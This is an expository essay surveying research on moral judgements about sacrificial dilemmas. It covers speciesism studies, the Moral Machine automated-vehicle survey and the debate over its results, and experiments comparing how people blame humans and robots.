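*Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies with 4,662 participants on whether people apply the same rule against harm to animals as to humans. The title comes from Robert Nozick, who discussed, without fully endorsing, the idea that we may sacrifice some animals to save others but may not do the same with people. Thomson thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five.

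In the first study, a virus will kill 100 individuals unless researchers infect ten healthy ones to find a vaccine. All the individuals belong to the same species, so those in one group are worth no more than those in the other. When the individuals were human, 65% of participants said that killing the ten would never be right, however many it saved. Only 36% said this about dogs and 25% about pigs. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating for killing the ten was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. Few participants simply counted the animals, contrary to what Nozick's slogan predicts. Most apparently applied the same kind of rule to pigs as to people, but gave it less weight for pigs.

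In later studies, people still treated humans and animals differently when the researchers described the animals as more intelligent and more capable of suffering than some of the humans. Caviola and colleagues call this speciesism, a preference based on species alone.

The results for guilt and for animals both count against additivity, because they suggest that people's reluctance to kill depends on whom they would be killing. In the example of the doctor and the shop assistant, the reluctance to act might be worth 8 points when acting would kill the doctor, but only 2 when it would kill the shop assistant. If the difference in social value is then worth 22 points, the results are the same as before, since 50 + 22 − 2 = 70 and 50 + 22 + 8 = 80. Swapping their places still gives the average reluctance, 5 points, but 3 of the 25 points that seemed to measure the doctor's social value come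 from an extra reluctance to kill her.

### Which differences may count

Some of the features in these studies might be good reasons for choosing one person over another, and philosophers disagree about which. Responsibility is the easiest to defend. If someone has to die in a fire, it seems fairer for it to be the person who lit it, because he could have avoided the danger and the others could not. Thomson's Mafia case relies on a similar thought. An opponent can reply that a firefighter has no time to determine guilt fairly, and that even an arsonist keeps his right not to be killed. Responsibility also comes in degrees, and crossing at a red light is much less serious than arson. The argument does not cover the man who stole from his grandmother, because he did not endanger anyone on the tracks. Anyone who sacrifices him for the theft is punishing him for something unrelated to the danger.

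The argument for considering social status appeals to consequences. William Godwin, an early utilitarian, argued in 1798 that some people benefit society more than others, so a person who can rescue only one victim from a burning building should choose a wealthy philanthropist over his own child. Few people have accepted this. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* explains that utilitarianism itself treats nobody's well-being as inherently more important than anyone else's. On that view, the reason to save the doctor is that her patients need her, so it no longer applies if she is about to retire.

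Kant's followers object even to this limited preference. Kant held that rational nature makes people priceless, so we cannot weigh them in a calculation of harms and benefits. A homeless man has that nature as much as a surgeon does. The preferences that Cikara and colleagues found look more like prejudice. Godwin's argument does not support them, because being American is not a service to anybody.

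Age is more difficult. A child who dies loses more years than a 70-year-old and has lived fewer, which some philosophers consider unfair to the child. Others reply that the 70-year-old has the same right to go on living, and that giving her life less weight because little of it remains discriminates against her. Jaques's supermarket car park example adds the practical objection that a general rule favouring the young would make ordinary places dangerous for the old.

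Kinship is different because it gives a reason to favour someone only to that person's relatives. Many philosophers think parents may or must put their own children first, and Godwin is unusual in denying it. But as Caviola and colleagues note, people can favour their relatives and still believe strangers have the same moral status. In Sharp's 1905 questionnaire, the switchman's own child was on the track. Any reason this gave the switchman would not apply to a stranger at the switch, and a designer who writes a rule for thousands of vehicles is a stranger to nearly everyone it will affect.

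Measuring the preferences more accurately would not settle any of these disputes. If a perfect experiment showed that the effect of a doctor's status was exactly 25 points, Godwin could say that people recognise how useful doctors are, his opponents could say that people are snobs, and both would have predicted the result. Asking people which features ought to count would not settle the disputes either. The 62% of California students who said that age was relevant were taking a side in the dispute over age, and they could have been wrong.

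Experiments can still weaken an argument that relies on a particular intuition. A philosopher might support a principle by pointing out that most people would sacrifice Chip, but some of those people would not sacrifice Tyrone and can give no reason for the difference. This objection works for race because hardly anyone defends the racial preference once it is pointed out. Many people do defend a preference for the young, so finding that preference in an experiment does not weaken an argument in the same way. Some rules for automated vehicles forbid the use of personal features, and such a ban needs a moral or legal justification whether or not the public shares the preference it overrules.

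## The Moral Machine survey and the dispute over its results

Testing many personal features at once, with different people in danger each time, requires a huge number of answers. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected them through the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016 and went viral. By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million visitors had made almost 40 million choices about what an automated vehicle should do in a crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) presented the results as the start of a global conversation about how to program such vehicles. Other researchers have since given the same scenarios to language models and trained algorithms on the visitors' answers, but psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what those answers mean.

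### Thirteen crashes

Visitors saw two pictures of a crash in which an automated vehicle's brakes had suddenly failed. In one, the vehicle stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other, it swerved and killed a different group. Each group had between one and five members, drawn from a cast of 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, an athlete, a dog and a cat. The question was "What should the self-driving car do?", and visitors could answer only by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

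Each session had 13 scenarios. Twelve tested six contrasts, twice each: people against pets, more characters against fewer, younger against older, women against men, fit against less fit, and higher against lower social value. The remaining scenario was completely random. In every scenario, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the vehicle stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the vehicle, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made nine factors and about 26 million possible scenarios.

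In one of these, the vehicle will kill a female doctor crossing on a red signal if it stays on course, and a male doctor crossing on green if it swerves. A visitor who wants it to stay on course may care about the signal, prefer to spare men, or think that vehicles shouldn't swerve. Researchers can't tell which from one answer, but the factors occur in many combinations over millions of answers, so they can estimate the influence of each factor separately. Varying who is in the vehicle's path works like paired framing, except that different visitors see the two versions.

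For the contrast in social value, Awad and colleagues sorted the characters into three levels. The homeless person and the criminal were at the low level, an ordinary man and woman at the neutral level, and the doctors, the executives and a pregnant woman at the high level. Awad and colleagues explain that the levels describe common perceptions of these characters. They do not endorse valuing any humans above others or suggest that vehicles should discriminate on this basis.

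Awad and colleagues' published estimate for status compares only the homeless person with the executives. Including the other characters gave a similar figure, but it would be harder to interpret, since a visitor might spare the pregnant woman for her unborn child or sacrifice the criminal for his crimes. When the researchers compared the characters one by one, they found that visitors spared the criminal less often than the dog.

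### What the estimates measure

Awad and colleagues measured each factor's influence by its average marginal component effect. This is the probability of sparing characters with a certain feature, minus the probability of sparing characters with the contrasting feature, averaged over the other factors.

Suppose visitors answer as in the invented example of the doctor and the shop assistant, where 70% spared the doctor when that required acting and 80% did when it didn't. On average, 75% spare the doctor and 25% spare the shop assistant, so the effect of being a doctor is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same answers give the effect of staying on course. When sparing the doctor requires swerving, 30% want the vehicle to stay on course, and when it doesn't, 80% do. On average, 55% want it to stay on course and 45% want it to swerve, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

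*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine estimates from the survey. Since one group always survives, the two groups' probabilities of survival add up to 1, and an effect of E means that (1 + E)/2 of the choices favored the more popular option.

| More popular choice | Effect | Share of choices this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Spare people rather than pets | 0.58 | 79% |
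| Spare more characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Spare the younger | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Spare those crossing legally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Spare those of higher status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Spare the fitter | 0.16 | 58% |
| Spare women | 0.12 | 56% |
| Spare pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Stay on course | 0.06 | 53% |

Age influenced respondents' choices almost as much as the number of lives did. Both had more than eight times as much influence as whether the car stayed on course, and even social status had nearly six times as much.

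The low ranking of staying on course does not show that people hardly care whether a vehicle acts. As in the 1993 study that compared Nazis with ordinary people, the ranking depends partly on which contrasts the researchers chose, and a homeless person and an executive are far apart in status. The scenarios also set staying on course against strong preferences about who should live. In Cohen and Quinlan's comparison with a footrace, a small head start rarely decides a race between unequal runners. Awad and colleagues expected the estimate for staying on course to rise if they included scenarios with similar groups on both sides. They had begun adding some to the website but left them out of the main results.

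Visitors also had to click to choose either outcome, so they could not let the vehicle continue by doing nothing. This may have weakened any reluctance to act. As in the doctor's case, the average does not show whether everyone was slightly reluctant or a few visitors never chose to swerve.

### Who answered, and from where

The survey's participants were self-selected. Most of those who answered optional questions about their background were men (27% were women), had been to college, and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues argue that the sample probably resembles the internet users who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early, but they warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

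The large sample makes the random error tiny (the standard error of the age estimate is 0.0008), but it cannot correct for differences between people who play a moral game online and people who don't. Awad and colleagues tried to correct for some of these differences by reweighting the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The effects kept the same direction and order, apart from the small preference for pedestrians. This is reassuring only if, for example, older women who visited the website think like older women who didn't.

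The website also left out the uncertainty of real crashes. Visitors knew for certain who each character was and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some other places with a history of French influence.

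The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than others for sparing people over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally varied little between clusters.

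A manufacturer who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to protect children more in São Paulo than in Tokyo. Copying local attitudes to status would be even harder to defend, because the preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A vehicle that followed it would protect poor people least in the countries where they are already furthest behind the rich.

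### Offering people equal treatment

Every answer on the Moral Machine sacrifices one group to save another. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this made the survey bad at detecting whether people want lives treated equally. They asked 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the US and British populations, how to program automated vehicles. Each question was about a single feature, such as age. About half of the participants had to choose, for example, between killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

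When participants had to choose a group, 96.1% would save the children and 87.7% would save women rather than men. When they could choose equal treatment, 77.3% did so for age and 97.9% for gender. Saving more lives was the only preference that remained more popular than equal treatment, by 60% to 39.7%.

In another of their experiments, 993 Americans chose which of two vehicles should be allowed on the road. One took account of features such as the number of lives at stake and whether it would have to act. The other also took account of age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first vehicle. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white people, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with racist vehicles.

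The two surveys also differed in that the Moral Machine asked about one crash at a time, while Bigman and Gray asked for a general policy, which is what Jaques thinks we should judge. This may help explain why the forced choices in Bigman and Gray's survey were so lopsided. On the Moral Machine, women survived in only about 56% of the choices between women and men, so many visitors must have based those choices on something other than gender, or had no consistent preference. Someone who has to choose a policy about gender, with no other information, can base the choice only on gender.

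### The original team's reply

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that an equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans. Its third answer was that the vehicle should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues observed that, on half of the questions, support for this answer was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than for "equal treatment". For age, support was 61.1% instead of 77.3%, and for the number of lives, 17.9% instead of 39.7%. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the participants came from a different online panel and did not include anyone from Britain.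 With the new wording, 92.6% still wanted vehicles to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The objection about wording is therefore much stronger for age than for gender.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age. Someone who always keeps the vehicle on course, for instance, spares the young and the old equally often. If millions of visitors had done this, the estimate for age would have been close to zero. That is correct, so the format alone did not create the preference for the young. But a visitor who thinks age should not count still needs another reason to choose one of the two pictures, and may fall back on age because none comes to mind.

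For a more direct test, Awad and colleagues used previously unpublished data. At the end of a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors. The slider for age, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and a visitor who wanted to treat them equally could leave it or place it in the middle. The researchers analyzed the answers of 585,531 people who had moved at least one slider. Equality was the most common answer for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course against swerving, but not for species, number, age or legal crossing. Visitors therefore most often answered that it should not matter whether the vehicle acted.

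Status was the only factor for which the two methods gave clearly different results. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the crash scenarios, but on the slider they tended to favour equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices in the crash scenarios may have revealed an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a vehicle acted on it. Similarly, the liberals who judged Chip and Tyrone differently insisted that race should not count.

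Paulo and colleagues doubt that the sliders are a fair test of Bigman and Gray's claim. Each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the visitor's own choices, and people may not like to contradict those choices. This makes the sliders weak evidence that people want vehicles to favour the young. But it makes the result for status more convincing, because there visitors departed from their earlier choices despite any wish to be consistent.

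### From equality to a rule

Neither side had said exactly what a vehicle should do to treat two people equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who ask for equality really want impartiality. They use the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which a choice is impartial if certain considerations do not influence it. A programmer who applies this definition still has to decide what the vehicle should do once those considerations are excluded.

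Suppose a vehicle is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Always staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between staying on course and swerving in successive crashes would all be impartial. Choosing at random gives the woman and the man the same chance of surviving. If the vehicle always stays on course, the woman dies only because she was in its way. Some people would not call that equal treatment, although her gender had nothing to do with it.

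The researchers gave 102 participants choices between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman to find out which impartial rule people prefer. Participants could save either person or choose an impartial rule, and they answered each question three times, with a different rule each time. They chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice, and 61% when it was alternation.

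The type of person made even more difference. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of the choices about gender and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age, preferring to save the child in the other 59%. Support for ignoring age was highest when the third answer was "treat equally", lower when it mentioned killing, and lowest when it spelled out a rule. Support for ignoring gender was about 90% or more every time. The samples differed, and the newest one was small, but the pattern suggests that people who want vehicles to ignore gender hold that view firmly, while many who say the same about age are less sure.

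Paulo and colleagues think people favor inaction because it does not involve a deliberate decision to kill someone, which would be an instance of the act-omission asymmetry. But participants may also have seen inaction as a simple way to avoid comparing two people, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

The popularity of inaction here is hard to reconcile with the Moral Machine results. Visitors to the website could have applied the same rule by keeping the vehicle on course in every crash. If 76% of them had done so and the rest had stayed on course and swerved equally often, the effect of staying on course would have been 0.76, rather than the reported 0.06. Part of the gap arises because many of the website's scenarios involved pets or groups of different sizes, where most people see a good reason to swerve. The rest may be due to differences between the samples, or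 to people approving of a policy that they would not follow when judging one crash at a time.

Inaction also gives bad results if it is the rule for every crash. Paulo and colleagues imagine a vehicle that is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. A vehicle that always stays on course will kill both. A better rule would first exclude any option that kills someone unnecessarily, then choose at random between left and right.

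### Popularity and permission

The philosopher John Harris argues that even if better surveys eventually showed what people want, this would not justify programming machines to do it. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he says that majorities are not necessarily right and that we cannot settle an ethical question by voting, any more than we can find out whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would prefer. He also complains that the website collected ill-informed preferences, which visitors gave instantly, as if playing a computer game.

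Harris's other objection is legal. In an English case from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to save themselves and a third man, and the court held that necessity was no defence to murder. Harris thinks the Moral Machine team showed no awareness of this law and assumed that a vehicle may kill innocent people when necessary.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that the law can change, and that in a democracy public preferences may properly influence how it changes, within the limits of constitutional rights. They also see an important difference between the sailors, who acted in an emergency, and a regulator, who can decide calmly and in advance for many crashes. They think public opinion should count for something in ethics, but accept that we must be able to reject some preferences. If 70% of a population were elderly and voted for vehicles that save the elderly, the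 result would be suspect.

These replies answer Harris's claim that the survey is useless, but not his claim that popularity cannot justify a rule. Visitors' preference for sparing the young, however strong, does not settle whether age should matter morally.

Awad and colleagues mostly agree. They write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but they want policymakers to be aware of it, because people who reject the rules that ethicists recommend may refuse to buy automated vehicles or tolerate them on the roads. A government that decides not to give children special protection should therefore be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a vehicle kills a child. Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the team, has since said that citizens should have a chance to voice their preferences, especially when specialists disagree.

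Awad and colleagues are less cautious near the end of the 2018 article, where they look forward to a community deciding what is right and wrong, and to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". This is compatible with their stated aim if the preferences are whatever the community decides after a public debate. But if they are the preferences that visitors expressed by clicking on pictures, Harris's objection applies in full.

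## How people judge robots that act or do nothing

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged only vehicles, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they would have wanted a human driver to choose differently. Psychologists test for such differences by giving one group a story about a person and another group the same story about a machine. If the groups judge the same choice differently, there is a human-robot asymmetry. A large asymmetry would be a problem for designers, because most of what experimenters know about acts and omissions comes from judgements of people and might not apply to machines.

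### The mine train

Much of this research uses a case that Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published in 2015. Some participants read about a repairman in a coal mine who is inspecting a switch when he notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. He can switch it onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a single miner working there. Other participants read the same story with "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in place of the repairman. As in the switch case, doing nothing lets the larger group die, and the single miner's death is a side effect of saving them.

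Participants first say whether it would be permissible to divert the train. They then learn what the agent did and rate how much blame it deserves, and in some studies they also say whether its choice was morally wrong. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) explains why these answers can differ. People can apply a norm before anyone has acted, but when they assign blame they also consider the agent's intentions and reasons, and whether it could have prevented the outcome. Someone may think that the repairman ought to divert the train and still blame him very little for doing nothing.

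### What people permit

In 2015, Malle and colleagues concluded that people apply different norms to humans and robots, and expect robots more strongly than humans to sacrifice one person to save several. The evidence about permissibility was weak. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 127 participants, they found a gap of 8 percentage points between the robot and the human (p = 0.36, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 36% of the time if there were no real difference).

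They also gave a Japanese translation to 503 people in Japan, then ran a second experiment with 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. In the second case, the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute that drops a load of coal onto the track. A worker standing behind the coal will fall through with it and die.

| Sample and case | Human may act | Robot may act |
|---|---|---|
| United States, switch (2015) | 65.4% | 73.5% |
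| Japan, switch | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| United States, chute | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japan, chute | 39.7% | 50.6% |

Japanese participants were about 10 points more willing to let the robot act in both cases. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this from the link with relational mobility in the 42-country survey, although they did not expect that link to apply to robots. Relational mobility is only a guess at the cause, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

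Later studies of Americans have mostly found no difference between the norms for humans and those for robots, so the original conclusion about norms has not held up in the United States. Scheutz and Malle, who devised the example of the pedestrian behind the parked truck, repeated the original study and could not distinguish the two sets of norms. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) says that Malle and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had held humans and robots to similar norms across thirteen studies. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies of road accidents in which people wanted human drivers and automated vehicles to make much the same choices.

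There may be an exception when someone's death is the means of saving the others. Chen and Xie cite an experiment by Chu and Liu (2023) in which more people thought a robot should sacrifice someone in this way than thought a human should. The chute case does not test this, because the coal stops the train and the worker's death is a side effect.

Judgements of wrongness differ even less between robots and humans. Malle and colleagues found a difference in 2015, but their later studies usually found none or only a weak one. In a 2016 experiment with the chute, 24% of participants said it was wrong for a robot to do nothing and 18% said it was wrong for a robot to act, compared with 20% and 25% for a human. Chance could easily have produced this pattern (p = 0.31). People were reluctant to call either choice wrong, presumably because each saves somebody.

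### Blame

Only the asymmetry in blame has lasted. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three experiments with 1,997 people in total. The table gives average blame ratings from two of them and from the 2021 experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
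|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, switch, with pictures | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 2016, chute, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 2016, chute, with a picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| 2021, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| 2021, chute, Japan and United States | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, acting rather than doing nothing raises blame more for a human than for a robot. In 2016, this was mainly because people blamed humans far more than robots for acting, though they also blamed humans slightly less for doing nothing. In 2021, it was because people blamed robots 8 or 9 points more for doing nothing, while blaming both about equally for acting.

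How studies treat people who refuse to blame a robot at all may explain part of this change. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of those who judged an artificial agent rejected it as a target of blame. Many of them set the slider to zero, which lowered the robot's averages whether it acted or not. Komatsu and colleagues excluded such people from their analysis. Excluding them raises both averages, which narrows the gap for acting and widens the gap for doing nothing.

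Researchers often summarise the asymmetry by saying that people blame robots more than humans for inaction. A designer could easily misread this as saying that people blame robots more for inaction than for killing someone, which was true in only two rows of the table. In both of the 2021 experiments, people blamed the robot less for leaving the train alone than for intervening.

The second 2016 experiment, the largest of the three with 941 participants, clearly failed to replicate the pattern. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for acting than for doing nothing, just as they did a human. The extra blame for acting was 13.4 points for the robot and 18.1 for the human, a difference too small to rule out chance. For the text-only version of the third experiment, Malle and Scheutz report p = 0.031, but an ordinary two-sided test of the same statistic gives about 0.06. The version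 with a picture gave p = 0.08. In 2021, the pattern for the chute was significant in the combined sample but not among the Americans alone.

Together, the studies still suggest a small, real effect. Komatsu and colleagues report that Scheutz and Malle found an average asymmetry of about a quarter of a standard deviation across several studies with more than 3,000 American participants. It was larger among people who had said that acting was permissible and then learned that the agent had done nothing. In the chute case, these people in both countries blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. Chen and Xie, summarizing the thirteen studies from 2025, also report that people blame robots more than humans for inaction.

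The effect also depends on the wording. In the first 2016 experiment, half the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", while the rest read about switching the train "onto the side rail". The first wording eliminated the asymmetry.

Blame also doesn't reliably indicate what people think of an agent overall. Participants in that experiment rated agents who diverted the train as more trustworthy, intelligent and likeable than agents who left it alone. This was true even of the human, whom they blamed more for diverting it.

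### The look of the robot

The words "repair robot" don't tell people what the robot looks like, so the 2016 experiments added drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a human, and an AI system built into a console. People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI system in much the same way as the human, and only the mechanical robot was blamed differently. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person for many, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

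Their data support this less well than it seems. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot, but not the humanoid one, was judged significantly differently from the human. However, a direct comparison between the two robots found no significant difference (p = 0.11). The result for the AI system is also puzzling, since a console looks less human than either robot. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people have no clear picture of an AI system and so judge it by what would be right for anyone.

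*Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021) reports two experiments on how people judge the same choices when made by humans and by robots that look more or less uncanny. Research at the University of Helsinki, as described in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*, compared a human, a plain robot, a somewhat humanoid robot called iRobot and a very humanoid one called iClooney. People judged the humanoid robots' decisions to be less ethically sound than the same decisions by the human or the plain robot. Because another set of experiments found that people treated a human-looking robot roughly as they treated a human, a manufacturer could not safely choose a robot's body on this evidence.

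### Telling people who programmed the robot

These stories did not mention a designer, but some participants thought of one. In studies before 2016, 25% to 35% of participants either denied that the robot had moral capacities or held its programmers responsible. Chen and Xie added the programmers to the story. In August 2025, they recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and gave each of them one of four versions of the mine train story. Participants judged a repairman, a robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves for programming the robot to divert the train.

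| Who is judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups differed significantly on both questions (p = 0.034 for permissibility and p = 0.006 for what the agent should do). The next table gives the differences between pairs of groups in percentage points.

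| Comparison | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman minus robot | 0.1 (p = 0.988) | −5.6 (p = 0.143) |
| Programmed robot minus robot | −9.2 (p = 0.029) | −10.4 (p = 0.008) |
| Engineers minus robot | −8.1 (p = 0.053) | −13.4 (p = 0.001) |
| Programmed robot minus repairman | −9.3 (p = 0.027) | −4.8 (p = 0.233) |
| Engineers minus repairman | −8.2 (p = 0.050) | −7.8 (p = 0.058) |

Chen and Xie infer that people apply stricter moral constraints once they can see human design behind the machine. They registered these analyses before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have picked out a lucky result. But there are ten p-values, and most are close to the usual threshold of 0.05. If we divide the threshold by ten to allow for the number of tests, only the 13.4-point difference between the engineers and the robot remains significant. With about 250 people in each group,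 the measured drop in permissibility was 9.2 points, but the true drop could plausibly be anything from 1 to 17 points.

Chen and Xie also suggest that people may hold designers and their machines to different standards. The experiment gives little support for this, because participants judged the engineers and the programmed robot almost identically. Whether the scenario mentioned the engineers seems to have affected judgments more than whether participants were asked to judge them. The evidence that people judge engineers more strictly than a repairman at the scene is even weaker, since neither difference is clearly statistically significant.

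The matching figures for the repairman and the robot fit the recent American results, but they are not strong evidence that there is no asymmetry in permissibility. With samples of this size, the true difference could easily be as large as 8 points in either direction. Chen and Xie also describe the act as directing the train toward the single miner, and similar wording removed the asymmetry in blame in 2016. More neutral wording might have produced different figures for the repairman and the robot.

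Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said that the agent should do it. Chen and Xie suggest that these participants saw the sacrifice as wrong but also as the best available choice, as some philosophers do. A company that asked its customers only one of these two questions would miss this combination of views.

Participants also explained their answers, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the explanations by theme. Most explanations in every group compared the number of lives. Some participants wrote that diverting the train is killing, while leaving it alone only allows deaths. This idea appeared in 14.2% of explanations about the repairman, 12.0% of those about the engineers, and 7.2% of those about either robot. People may therefore think less about the difference between acting and not acting when the agent is a machine. The groups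 of answers are small, and Chen and Xie treat the analysis as exploratory.

### Rescues, life support and advice

In the mine train case, saving more people always requires acting, so people would give the same answers whether they expect robots to save the most lives or to intervene. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on a rescue in which the agent has to act and chooses only whom to save. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent person than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

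*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes a case in which two drunk people have caused an emergency at sea. People disapproved when a rescue robot saved the two, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. They seem to give the human more freedom to choose and to expect the robot to choose correctly. If they only expected robots to save as many lives as possible, they would have approved of saving the two. A preference for inaction cannot explain the result either.

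The finding is consistent with the results for the mine train, where all five miners are innocent. But if a designer relied on those results to build a rescue robot that simply saves the most people, people would dislike its choices whenever the larger group was at fault. To match people's judgments, the robot would have to decide, while people were drowning, who was to blame for the accident.

Another eight experiments, with 5,837 people, were about doctors and life support. Participants approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the doctor continued the treatment. This looks like the reverse of the mine train result, since people objected to the machine that ended the default course but not to the one that continued it. A dislike of machines that act does not explain the result, though, because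 the difference also disappeared when the doctor actively ended the patient's life at the patient's request.

Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found this aversion across driving, legal, medical and military decisions, so people may simply dislike machines making any moral decision. Laakasuo replies that a general aversion should apply equally to every decision, and it doesn't. For example, people accept human nurses, but not robot nurses, forcing a patient to take medication, yet they accept either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.

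The aversion extends to machines that only advise. In experiments on artificial moral advisers, people trusted them less than human advisers and expected them to give utilitarian advice. They also trusted both human and artificial advisers less when the advice was utilitarian. People may therefore expect utilitarian advice from a machine without wanting it.

### Three explanations

These differences may arise because people see machines as having less of a mind than humans. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) distinguishes agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. It found that people judged machines more like humans when they thought the machines had more agency, but not when they thought the machines had more experience. If this explanation is right, the asymmetries should shrink as machines seem more capable,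 and a survey from 2015 may already be out of date.

Japanese participants credited robots with more agency and more experience than American participants did, but these ratings did not predict how the two countries differed in what people permitted robots to do or in how many people refused to judge the robots.

How a company describes its machine can also change who gets the blame. In seven experiments, *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) compared ratings of robots and humans after good and bad outcomes. When the story described the robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw an AI system as having a more human-like mind blamed it more for real misdeeds such as racist photo tagging, and gave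 less blame to the company when they had to divide it. The researcher had given some of the systems a name, age, height and hobby. These findings don't show which way a vehicle should steer, but a designer could use them to shift blame onto her product, so regulators have good reason to be wary of vehicles presented as human-like.

Komatsu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on sympathy for the human. People can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill a man, so they forgive the repairman who does nothing. They cannot imagine what would make a robot hesitate, so they do not make the same allowance for it. This explains why people can hold humans and robots to the same norms and still blame them differently. It also fits with *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), which found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether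 it was human. If the asymmetry comes from sympathy with someone in a terrible position, it should disappear in cases where there is nothing to sympathise with.

The account explains the 2021 results better than those of 2016, when the larger gap was in blame for acting. It also needs a direct test, in which experimenters could give the robot a reason for doing nothing, such as doubt about whether its sensors had correctly detected the four miners, and see whether people blamed it less. Until someone does this, a designer can reasonably expect the public to be less willing to excuse a car that fails to swerve than a panicking driver who does the same, and she should be able to explain why the car stayed in its lane. But she cannot conclude that the car should have swerved, since people may blame it even more for swerving.

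The remaining explanation is that people judge a machine differently when they think about who made it. Chen and Xie suggest two possible reasons. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, which is close to Jaques's point that an algorithm is a policy. Or they may object to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions at all. Participants' own explanations give some support to the second reason. The view that robots should not make such decisions appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed robot, but in only 5.6% of those about the engineers.

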